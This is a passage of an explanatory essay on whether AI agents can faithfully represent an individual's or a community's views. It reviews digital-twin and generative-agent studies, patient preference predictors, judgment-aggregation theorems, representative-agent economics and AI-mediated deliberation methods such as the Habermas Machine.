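Some of the improvement comes from biographical facts. In the interviews, participants directly answer about one survey question in ten, and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The interview agents did better than the survey agents on background, work and religion, while the survey agents did better on attitudes. A two-hour interview with Ana would probably reveal her asthma, but perhaps not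 how she weighs her health against 3,000 euros.

Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They suspect that once the model has the relevant facts about someone, further detail doesn't change its predictions much.

### Does the agent follow the person or her group?

Park and colleagues also tested directly whether the agents stereotyped people. They compared each agent's answers with the person's own and with those of a demographic agent, which was given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Agents with both interview and survey data matched the person on 73 per cent of answers and the demographic agent on 69 per cent. Agents with only the interview matched the demographic agent slightly more often than the person, on 72 per cent of answers against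 69 per cent.

When agents built from interviews or surveys differed from the demographic prediction, they matched the person about 60 per cent of the time, while the demographic prediction was right in only about a quarter of those cases. So if Ana's agent answers differently from the typical owner, there is reason to take its answer seriously.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how accurate agents are for people like Ana, whose answers differ from those their group traits suggest. The best agents departed from the demographic prediction on 31 per cent of answers and were right on about 60 per cent of those, or 19 per cent of all answers. The participants themselves departed from it on about 40 per cent, so the agents got only about half of those answers right. When a participant's answer matched the prediction, the agents were right about nine times in ten. An agent of this quality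 would be much safer for one of the 36 owners in favour than for Ana.

The agents were less accurate in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview agents' choices were off by 0.28 on average and the demographic agents' by 0.27. Guessing the average choice for everyone would also have been off by 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people describe their values but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. This is a problem for personal agents, because negotiating with a builder over Ana's money is more like these games than a survey.

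Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but made the revisions afterwards. Other academics can apply for the participants' survey answers, but the interviews remain private.

### Five hundred answers and 164 new outcomes

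The other main evidence comes from Columbia University, where Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) created Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The questions cover personality, reasoning, economic preferences and well-known psychology experiments, and took each person almost two and a half hours in total. Digital twins built from the dataset were tested on questions whose human answers they had not been given. They were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent of the retest ceiling.

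Peng and colleagues point out that this first test didn't compare the twins with demographic personas. It also relied on well-known experiments, whose results may have been in the model's training data. They therefore ran 19 new studies with 1,784 members of the same panel. The studies measured 164 outcomes registered in advance, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, with all of one person's earlier answers in its prompt, and it answered the same questions as that person.

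They measured accuracy by distance, so a near miss earned partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\text{average distance between the person's answer and the twin's}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
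|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers produced no significant gain in accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but it remained weak, and Peng and colleagues liken it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal information scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers changed with the version.) Other models and settings, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers fine-tuned on the panel's data, didn't help much, and the highest correlation under any setup was 0.232.

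### How to read a high score

Dividing by the retest ceiling makes the twins look very good. The panel's retest accuracy in the original Twin-2K-500 study was about 0.817, and 0.748 divided by 0.817 is 92 per cent. But random answers, with no model at all, get 77 per cent by the same method. A fairer score starts counting at chance:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{\text{retest}-\text{chance}}=\frac{0.748-0.629}{0.817-0.629}\approx 63\%$$

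| | Divided by the ceiling | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 77% | 0% |
| Model with no personal information | 90% | 56% |
| Demographic persona | 91% | 62% |
| Digital twin | 92% | 63% |

These percentages are approximate because the retest used questions from the original dataset rather than the 164 new outcomes, on which people may be more or less consistent.

Correcting for chance still gives an agent credit for what it could have inferred from group traits. Using the demographic persona's score as the baseline instead of chance isolates what the agent gained from the individual's data. On this measure, the twins cover only 3 per cent of the distance between the persona and the ceiling. In Park and colleagues' revised results, the interview agents cover 47 per cent, and the agents with both interviews and surveys cover 65 per cent. The two projects' headline scores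 are close, but these results suggest that Park and colleagues' agents would learn much more about Ana herself than the twins would.

An agent can also score above the retest ceiling. Suppose an undecided tenant would answer "in favour" eight times out of ten. If asked twice, she would give the same answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is her ceiling. An agent that always answers "in favour" would match her 80 per cent of the time, so it would score 118 per cent of the ceiling without capturing her doubts.

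Averaging can inflate the result further. On the personality questionnaire, the best agents in the revised paper had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants, whose own retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.91, but the paper's normalised score is 1.00. The researchers calculate a ratio for each participant before averaging, so a few people with very low retest scores can presumably pull the average up.

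### Why 0.83 and 0.20 measure different things

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between the interview agents' personality scores and those of the participants, while the mega-study's average is 0.197. As Peng and colleagues point out, the two groups calculated different correlations, so these figures don't show that interviews work four times as well as questionnaires.

Park and colleagues compare each person's scores on several traits with those of her agent. A high correlation means the agent's scores tend to be high and low on the same traits as the person's. Peng and colleagues instead compare many people's answers with those of their twins, one outcome at a time.

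Suppose a survey asks the tenants to rate a working lift, a new bicycle rack and smoking in the hallway from 1 to 7. Nearly everyone rates the lift high and the smoking low. If an agent answers 7, 4 and 1 for every tenant, its answers will correlate highly with Ana's, and with those of nearly all her neighbours. But it gives every tenant the same answer to each question, so its answers don't show how Ana differs from the others.

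The personality results show the same effect. Park and colleagues' demographic agents, which had only five facts about each person, still reached 0.73. The useful comparisons are therefore 0.73 with 0.83 in their study and 0.145 with 0.197 in the mega-study, and personal data helped in both.

### Why the two projects disagree about accuracy

The difference in accuracy is harder to explain. Personal data made Park and colleagues' agents at least nine points more accurate, but it barely improved the accuracy of the Columbia twins. The newer model isn't the main reason, because GPT-4o's interview agents also beat its demographic agents by nine points. The greater richness of interviews over questionnaires doesn't seem to be the reason either, since Park and colleagues' survey agents were as accurate as their interview agents.

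Some of the difference comes from how the studies scored answers and what they compared the agents with. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, while the Columbia team also gave credit for near misses, which narrows the gap between good and bad guesses. The Columbia team's demographic personas also included 14 facts, such as income, religion and employment, so they were harder to beat than personas with only five.

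The most likely explanation is that the two projects asked different kinds of question. Park and colleagues' agents mostly had to predict survey answers from other survey answers, or from an interview about the same broad areas of life. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about things like hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles. The money games support this explanation, because Park and colleagues' agents gained no accuracy from personal data there, even though they had the same transcripts and model as for the surveys.

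Both groups also tried conventional statistical models, which learn from other people's answers to the question they have to predict. When Peng and colleagues trained one on the full personal data of 650 participants, its between-person correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain little information about the new outcomes, whichever model is used. Park and colleagues' equivalent model got 72.6 per cent of the survey questions right, about the same as their best prompted agents. Their fine-tuned language model reached 75.2 per cent, but it too had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

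For Ana, this makes which questions she is asked more important than how many. A record of how she voted on the roof, the boiler and last year's service charge would probably help her agent more than a long personality test. That record would help less if the next motion were to let an AI system screen new tenants.

### How the twins go wrong

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distort the people they are based on. The most basic is under-dispersion, meaning the twins differ too little from each other. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than the real people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were also closer on average to those of the model with no personal information (0.175 away) than to those of their own humans (0.252 away).

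Under-dispersion isn't always a fault in a personal agent. An agent with little information about Ana can reduce its likely error by answering near the middle of the scale, just as a forecaster with no data for tomorrow predicts average weather. But Ana may mistake a cautious guess for knowledge of her views. If her agent rates her support for the renovation at 4 out of 7, that may mean she is lukewarm, or only that the agent has too little information to tell.

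The twins were even closer to the demographic personas than to the default, at a distance of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news item on the study's publication in *Science Advances*, describes this stereotyping as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual woman. This is the same mistake as treating Ana as a typical owner, but here the agent makes it despite having the woman's 500 answers.

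The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of this difference may reflect people's own inconsistency more than the agents. In Park and colleagues' revised results, the least educated and poorest participants were the hardest to predict, but their own answers also changed most between the two sessions. Personal data reduced the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 points to between 1.7 and 4.0, while the gap in participants' own consistency was 3.5.

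The other two distortions come from opinions and knowledge that the person doesn't have. Compared with their humans, the twins were more trusting of other people, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues call this ideological bias. They use "hyper-rationality" for the twins' tendency to get factual questions right when their humans got them wrong. A hyper-rational agent might silently correct Ana's mistake about the cost of the renovation, and so report the view she would hold if she knew the real cost as the view she holds now.

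With newer models and richer data, some of these distortions have shrunk but not disappeared. Park and colleagues found that demographic agents' answers had 70 per cent of the spread of real people's answers, while those of agents given both interviews and surveys had 87 per cent. Agents given both also agreed with the person more often (73 per cent) than with a model that had no information about her (64 per cent), which reverses the Columbia result. Hyper-rationality in the money games didn't decrease.

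### Guessing what a patient would want

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. When patients are too ill to speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and relatives or other surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no choice. Neither being chosen by the patient nor having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand made surrogates more accurate.

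Statistics about other patients can predict a patient's treatment preferences as well as a surrogate can. Smucker and colleagues (2000) reported this in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do*. A modal preference is the most common one, so predicting it for every patient is the medical equivalent of voting in favour for every owner.

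In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) propose surveying a large number of people about the treatments they would want, then using a computer model to predict from the results what a patient with similar characteristics would want. The case for the predictor is that more patients might get the treatment they would have chosen, and that relatives might find the decision less of a burden.

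The main objection is that a prediction of this kind is about people like the patient and not about her. Many people think a court shouldn't find against someone merely because most members of his group are guilty, even if the odds are high. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, argues that anyone who takes that worry seriously in court should also take it seriously in hospital. A patient who refuses a ventilator has her own reasons, and a prediction based on her age and sex ignores them.

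Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) conclude in *Autonomy-Based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* that such objections don't justify rejecting the predictor. A good argument for their view is that a court can dismiss a case when it lacks evidence about the individual, but a hospital has to decide whether to treat the patient, and the alternative to statistics may be a relative's guess that is no more accurate. Many patients would presumably care more about getting the right treatment than about what kind of evidence led to it. But this reasoning would justify using the predictor only for people who don't object to it, and some patients may want their daughter to decide even if she is more likely to be wrong.

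In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) try to meet the objection by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate and would also reflect her own values and reasons more directly.

This reply holds only if the model uses the information it has about the patient. The Columbia twins had hundreds of answers from each person, yet were no more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts. A personalised predictor with the same weakness would still decide from group statistics, but its access to her records would make the decision look personal. Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but they come from survey questions rather than treatment choices.

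The medical precedent also supports an agent for Ana less than it might seem to. Being right 68 per cent of the time may be acceptable for a patient who can't speak, because nobody can ask her what she wants. Ana is only absent from a meeting, so the association could send her a message.

If she can't be reached, her agent's developer can at least check whether her data make a difference. He could replace her records with those of an owner who supports the renovation, keep the demographic details the same, and run the agent again. If it gives the same vote and reasons for both owners, it is voting for owners in general.

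## Does a community have a view that one agent could represent?

An agent that votes on behalf of owners in general is a poor personal agent, but it might be a good community agent if owners in general had a collective view. The 58 to 42 tally gives the association an apparent view, but only on a single question with two possible answers. When there are several connected questions or a third option, the majority votes can contradict each other even if each member's own views are consistent.

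### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose Ana and two other members, Boris and Clara, have to advise the association. All three agree that it should renovate if the heating is unsafe and there are funds for the work, and otherwise not.

| | Is the heating unsafe? | Are there funds? | Renovate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Boris | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
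| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Everyone agrees that the association should renovate if the heating is unsafe and there are funds, and each person's answers are consistent with that. But an agent that reports the majority's answer to each question has to tell the builder that the heating is unsafe, that there are funds, and that the association shouldn't renovate.

A majority of a group can accept every premise of an argument while a majority also rejects its conclusion. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) treats it as a general problem for groups, called the discursive dilemma. In one example, three employees would give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different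 condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition. An agent that reasoned from the conditions the majority accepts would give up a pay rise that every employee wants to keep.

The contradiction arises only when the majorities consist of different people. If all 58 members in favour of the renovation accept both of its conditions, each condition has at least 58 supporters, and the agent's report is consistent. The questions can also come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and their earlier votes bear on the answer. A community agent that takes a new poll on every question could easily commit the association to three things it can't do together.

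A better way of counting can't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that no rule for turning individual judgments into group judgments can meet three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete (for each claim, the group accepts it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). Universal domain requires the rule to work for every possible combination of individual judgments that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which view. Systematicity requires it to treat all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict. The proof covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

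The three advisers are enough to show why. Exactly two of them accept each of these claims: "the heating is unsafe", "there are funds", and "these are not both true". A rule that ignores who holds which view and treats all claims alike must therefore give all three the same verdict. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires the group to accept "both are true", which implies that the heating is unsafe, a claim the group has rejected.

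Real groups cope by dropping one of the conditions. They can drop anonymity and let the chairman decide hard cases. They can drop systematicity, vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, although members may disagree about which claims are the premises. For example, someone who is certain that the association shouldn't renovate may infer that the heating can't be so bad. Or they can drop completeness and endorse only claims with very broad support. With k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. The advisers' three questions would require at least 67 of the association's 100 members to agree, so the agent would have no position on a renovation that 58 of them support.

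The same choice arises when a language model is asked to summarise "what the members think". Its answer will be fluent either way, and the members may never learn which of their votes it disregarded.

### Three options and Arrow's theorem

In a second paper with the same main title, List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with older results about preferences. Those older results apply even to a single decision if it has more than two options. Suppose the association could also replace only the heating.

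| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Full renovation | Nothing | Heating only |
| 30 | Heating only | Full renovation | Nothing |
| 42 | Nothing | Heating only | Full renovation |

The 28 would rather do nothing than have builders in twice. The full renovation still beats doing nothing by 58 to 42. But doing nothing beats replacing the heating by 70 to 30, and replacing the heating beats the full renovation by 72 to 28. Whichever plan an agent announces as the association's choice, a majority would prefer one of the others.

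The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options, made by a finite number of voters, into one consistent group ranking. He added two modest demands: the group must prefer one option to another if every member does, and its ranking of two options may depend only on how the members rank those two. The only rules that meet these demands make one member a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

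Many groups have a clear majority for one option over all the others, and neither theorem implies that every group is incoherent. The theorems rule out a method that meets all of these conditions and produces a coherent view from every group. A vendor who promises such a method has dropped at least one of the conditions without saying so.

### The representative consumer

Economists have their own version of a community agent. Many of their models replace millions of households with one "representative consumer", whose purchases equal everyone's purchases added together. William Gorman worked out in 1953 when such a consumer can exist. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, give his condition as

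$$D\Big(p,\ \sum_i y_i\Big)=\sum_i D_i(p,\,y_i)$$

Here p stands for the prices, yᵢ is person i's income, and Dᵢ is what she buys at those prices with that income. D is what the representative buys with everyone's income combined. The equation has to hold however the income is divided, and that requires each person's demand to have the form

$$D_i(p,\,y_i)=\alpha_i(p)+\beta(p)\,y_i$$

People may differ in α, the part of their spending that doesn't depend on income. But β has no subscript i, so everyone must spend an extra euro in the same way. Suppose Ana spends 10 of every extra 100 euros on heating and a neighbour spends 30. If 100 euros of income move from Ana to the neighbour, total income is unchanged but total spending on heating rises by 20 euros. A representative who knows only total income can't predict that rise.

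For shared goods such as a building renovation, as opposed to private purchases, Jackson and Yariv ask when one person's utility (a number for how much she values an outcome) can match a weighted average of the members' utilities. For people who differ in a single characteristic a, they show that utility must take the form h(a)f(x) + g(x), where x is the plan. A building would meet this condition if all the tenants agreed on how much warmth and expense each plan would bring, and differed only in how much weight they gave to warmth. One imaginary tenant with the average weight could represent them all. If the tenants differ in how strongly they dislike risk, the standard utility formulas don't meet the condition. Averaging the utilities of people who each have a constant degree of risk aversion produces a utility whose risk aversion changes with the stakes, unlike that of any of the people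 represented.

A more serious objection, from Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), is that even a representative who buys exactly what the group buys can have the wrong preferences. Kirman describes a case with two consumers, for which Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984.

| | Prefers |
|---|---|
| First consumer | What she buys in situation B |
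| Second consumer | What he buys in situation B |
| Representative consumer | What the two buy together in situation A |

This is possible because the representative ranks only the totals. An economist chooses that ranking to reproduce the pair's combined purchases at every set of prices and incomes, without considering either person's satisfaction. A policy adviser who relied on this ranking would recommend A, which makes both people worse off. The two rankings would agree if someone always distributed income in the best way according to a fixed standard of social welfare. But *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a representative consumer can exist even when income isn't distributed that way.

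Kirman also warns that a representative fitted before a change may not fit afterwards. He cites a model in which new limits on buying shares with borrowed money affect only some investors, so predictions of the market's reaction based on the old representative investor are wrong. A community agent fitted to the tenants' answers in spring could fail in the same way after a summer rent increase that only renters pay. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that even consumers with identical preferences and nearly equal incomes can, in total, behave unlike any single consumer. Kirman concluded that economists should stop using the representative individual.

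Economists kept using the representative agent anyway because it is convenient and sometimes accurate enough. A community agent that only has to forecast a vote can also be useful without meeting Gorman's condition. Kirman's example matters more for an agent that negotiates. If the agent has learned to reproduce the tenants' past decisions and then picks the builder's offer that "the association" would prefer, its past accuracy doesn't show that the offer would make any tenant better off.

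### What an agent can report instead

An agent can be useful even if the community has no single view. It can report any of several things that do exist, as long as it makes clear which one it is reporting.

| What the agent reports | Example | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of views | 58 in favour, 42 against | How many people hold each view | One position to act on |
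| The median | Replace the heating only | A position that beats the others, if views lie on one line | How far everyone else is from it |
| A consensus statement | "The building needs repairs at a fair price" | Shared ground, in words | How much disagreement remains, and about what |
| A proportional slate | Five statements for 20 members each | The larger viewpoints and their reasons | One position, and small minorities |
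| The decision of a recognised procedure | "The association has voted to renovate" | One position with a known origin | The reasons and the dissent |

Reporting the distribution of views avoids the discursive dilemma. Two of the three advisers think the heating is unsafe, two think there are funds and one would renovate. All three figures can be true together because the agent isn't asserting any of the views it counts. But separate figures for each question still don't show how members' answers overlap. If 65 of the 100 members think the heating is unsafe and 65 think there are funds, the number who think both could be anywhere from 30 to 65.

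AI researchers discuss related options under the name "pluralism". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate people who disagree. A model with distributional pluralism matches the distribution of answers in a target population, so if 58% of people are in favour, it answers "in favour" in about 58 of 100 runs. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions a society considers acceptable), gives all the reasonable answers in one response. A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts the perspective its user specifies, such as that of a renter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerability, so Ana's own agent also fits this third category.

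Only a distributionally pluralistic model shows how common each view is, and only if its proportions are right, which has to be established by measurement. But such a model is dangerous as a spokesperson, because if the builder asks it once, there is a 42 per cent chance that it will say the association is against the work. An Overton-pluralistic agent would give the builder both sides, but it might give Ana's objection as much space as a view that 90 members share, or leave it out as unreasonable. With a steerable agent, someone has to choose the perspective first, and in a divided association that choice can decide the answer.

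### The member in the middle

When people's views lie along a line, the median is the position with half the group on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Kirman mentions this as an exception to Arrow's theorem.

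The association's three plans have a natural order, from doing nothing to new heating only to full renovation. The cycle arises because 28 members rank both extremes above the middle plan. If those 28 made new heating their second choice, it would beat full renovation by 72 to 28 and doing nothing by 58 to 42. An agent could then report it as the association's position with some confidence, even though only 30 members put it first.

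List and Pettit describe an equivalent for connected questions. If an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it, the majority view will be consistent. It will be the view of the person in the middle. The three advisers can't form such a row. Boris alone thinks the heating is safe, Ana alone thinks there are no funds, and Clara alone would renovate, so all three would have to stand at an end of a row that has only two ends.

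Discussion may align people's views, and some theorists of democracy value it partly for that reason. But an agent's developer shouldn't assume that a community's views have aligned. Tenants can care about cost, noise and warmth in any combination, and a package built from the median view on each may be one that nobody wants.

### A statement that most people can accept

The best-known attempt to use AI to find common ground is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 after experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They went through the same steps of opinion, draft, critique and revision as in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

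*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include several of the original researchers, describes the system as a simulated election. One language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32. A second predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote, and the system converts these predictions into a ranking for each participant. It then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and can resolve cycles. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and then criticise the winner. One question takes about 15 minutes.

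*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and the groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first statements weighted opinions by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority opinions extra weight. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high ratings.

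*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how the team repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. In April and May 2023, groups of four or five people discussed the same nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. On some topics, the views of separate groups shifted in the same direction.

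This is good evidence that a language model can write statements that small groups like. It is less clear whether such a statement is the group's view, because the participants' opinions changed during the procedure, and the statement partly describes a view that the procedure helped create. A good meeting also helps create the view that the group ends up with. But if five of 100 tenants go through the procedure, their statement is weak evidence of what the other 95 think.

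People can also agree on a statement and still disagree about what to do. All 100 members might endorse "the building needs repairs at a fair price", and the builder still wouldn't know whether to start.

Choosing a rule to pick the winning statement also involves a judgement about fairness. Suppose the 58 members in favour would rate "renovate now" at 7 out of 7 and the 42 against would rate it at 2. Those in favour would rate "fix the damp first and decide the rest next year" at 4, and those against would rate it at 5. The first statement has the higher average, 4.9 against 4.42, and a majority ranks it first. The second is better for whoever is least satisfied, because its lowest rating is 4 instead of 2. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues tried both kinds of rule in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings to ratings, because ratings assume that one person's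 7 means the same as another's and let people gain influence by exaggerating. But Arrow's theorem applies to any rule based on rankings. The Schulze method gives up the requirement that a third option not affect the choice between two others, so the model that writes the drafts can influence which of two statements wins by adding another.

Tessler and colleagues regard the explicit voting rule as an advantage because designers can inspect and adjust it, for example to amplify minorities. They hope that AI mediation could ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of achieving equality, mass participation and serious deliberation together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's training data, target and voting rule all contain choices about what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with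 LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't say people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. If some of the tenants' disagreement is reasonable and permanent, a system that searches for agreement will tend to understate the importance of that disagreement.

### Several statements, in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that preserves a group's disagreements. It condenses many people's written opinions into a short list, or slate, of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint. Like the Habermas Machine, it uses a language model to write statements that nobody had proposed and to predict how people would rate them. The paper uses the 2016 Brexit referendum to show why new options matter. Voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break, so an intermediate option couldn't win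 no matter how many people would have supported it.

They also define what makes a slate fair. Suppose there are n members and k statements, and uᵢ(α) measures how fully statement α captures member i's view. A slate has balanced justified representation if it is possible to match every member to one of its statements, with n/k members for each (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and threshold θ satisfy

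$$|S|\ge\frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

Here ω(i) is the statement matched to member i, and α can be any statement, including one not on the slate. A group S that satisfied these conditions would have a good complaint, because it is large enough to deserve its own statement, its members agree on one that suits them all, and each was matched to a worse one.

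For the association, each statement on a five-statement slate represents 20 members. For simplicity, suppose members care only whether their statement is for or against the renovation. A slate with one statement in favour and four against fails, because at least 38 supporters get a statement they reject. Without the balance requirement it would pass, since the one statement in favour could represent every supporter. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) makes the same point about slates that give two opinions equal space when one is much more common.

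A slate of three statements in favour and two against passes the test, with two opponents matched to a statement in favour. But a slate of two in favour and three against also passes, because it matches only 18 supporters to a statement against, and they need 20 for a complaint. A slate can therefore pass the test and still suggest that most members are against the renovation, so an agent that presents one should also report how many members are for and against.

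The definition helps Ana even less. The nine owners who are against are too few to claim one of five statements; the slate would need at least twelve. They do better if they share a statement with the renters who are against, but the renters may have different reasons.

The method builds a slate by first searching for the statement that best suits some bloc of n/k members, judged by the least satisfied person in the bloc. It then sets that bloc aside and repeats the search with the remaining members. Fish and colleagues proved that this always achieves balanced justified representation if the language model answers every query perfectly. No model does, so they tested the queries separately and then tried the whole method on American opinions about abortion policy. They used free-text answers from 100 people to produce five statements. A second sample of 100 people then rated statements, and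 the researchers divided these people into equal blocs, each matched to one of the five statements. In this second sample, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

That is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, although it comes from one small trial. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. It also notes that anyone can get a group statement by prompting a chatbot, but then members have no explicit rule to examine. In exchange for the guarantee, the group gets five statements rather than a single answer, so the method is suited to telling the builder what the tenants care about but not to accepting his offer.

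### Decisions, customs and promises

To accept an offer, the agent needs a decision, and a group can make one without sharing a view. If the association's rules let a simple majority of members decide, the vote of 58 to 42 makes renovation its decision. An agent can report this decision without claiming that the members agree or that renovation would beat every other plan, and anyone with the rules and the record of the vote can easily check the report. But the result depends on the rule as well as on the members. Ana, Boris and Clara would recommend renovation if their rule were to vote on the two conditions, and would oppose it if they voted on it directly. It therefore matters who may adopt a rule for everyone.

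A community has customs, promises and a history as well as its members' opinions. Suppose the association promised a neighbour who uses a wheelchair that the lift would never be out of service for more than a day. Even a member who thinks the promise was foolish can acknowledge that the association made it. An agent that knew about the promise could tell the builder, without polling anyone, that the lift has to keep running. It would represent the association better than an agent that had perfect survey data but didn't know about the promise.

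List and Pettit's work supports this reply up to a point. They observe that associations have to justify their actions by their charters, and that any group with a purpose has a record of past judgments to respect. A group that takes its commitments seriously will sometimes have to overrule its current majority, so its position on a question can differ from what most of its members think. A community agent could also use this record to help members without guessing anyone's opinion. For example, it could warn them in September that a motion conflicts with what they decided in January.

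However, it is hard to tell whether an agent has understood a practice or only learned its usual results. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely language models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though the models differed greatly in how well they followed the policy. An agent could likewise match every past decision of the association for the wrong reasons. This would show only in a new case where those reasons led to a different decision, such as a cheap offer that would put the lift out of action for a week.

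Some practices also consist of people doing things together. An article in *Communications of the ACM* criticises the Habermas Machine on the grounds that deliberation is a social process, in which people build trust and learn what others value by disagreeing. On this view, an agent that spares the tenants an argument also takes away part of what made them a community. That seems right for neighbours who will share a building for years, but less so for respondents to a national survey, who will never meet.

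Customs and promises can't settle every question, though. Members may remember the promise about the lift differently, and whoever describes the association's customs to the agent can leave some out. Many questions aren't covered by any custom or promise. If the charter doesn't mention renovations and nobody has promised anything, the agent can report how the members are divided, but it has no decision to report until they vote.

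## How accurately do language models reproduce the views of groups?

If the association has just held a poll, a community agent can report the result to show how members are divided. Otherwise it has to predict the result. A language model will give percentages for any group a user describes, and researchers can check these predictions against surveys of real people.

### Measuring the error

A typical test gives the model a multiple-choice question and a description of a group. The model predicts what share of the group will choose each answer, and the researchers measure how far the prediction is from the real shares. A common measure is total variation distance:

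$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|p_k-q_k|$$

Here pₖ is the real share of people who choose answer k, and qₖ is the predicted share. The sum counts every misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it doesn't belong, so the formula halves the total. The result is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to make the prediction correct.

Suppose two agents predict which of the three plans each of the association's 100 members likes best.

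| | Full renovation | Heating only | Nothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
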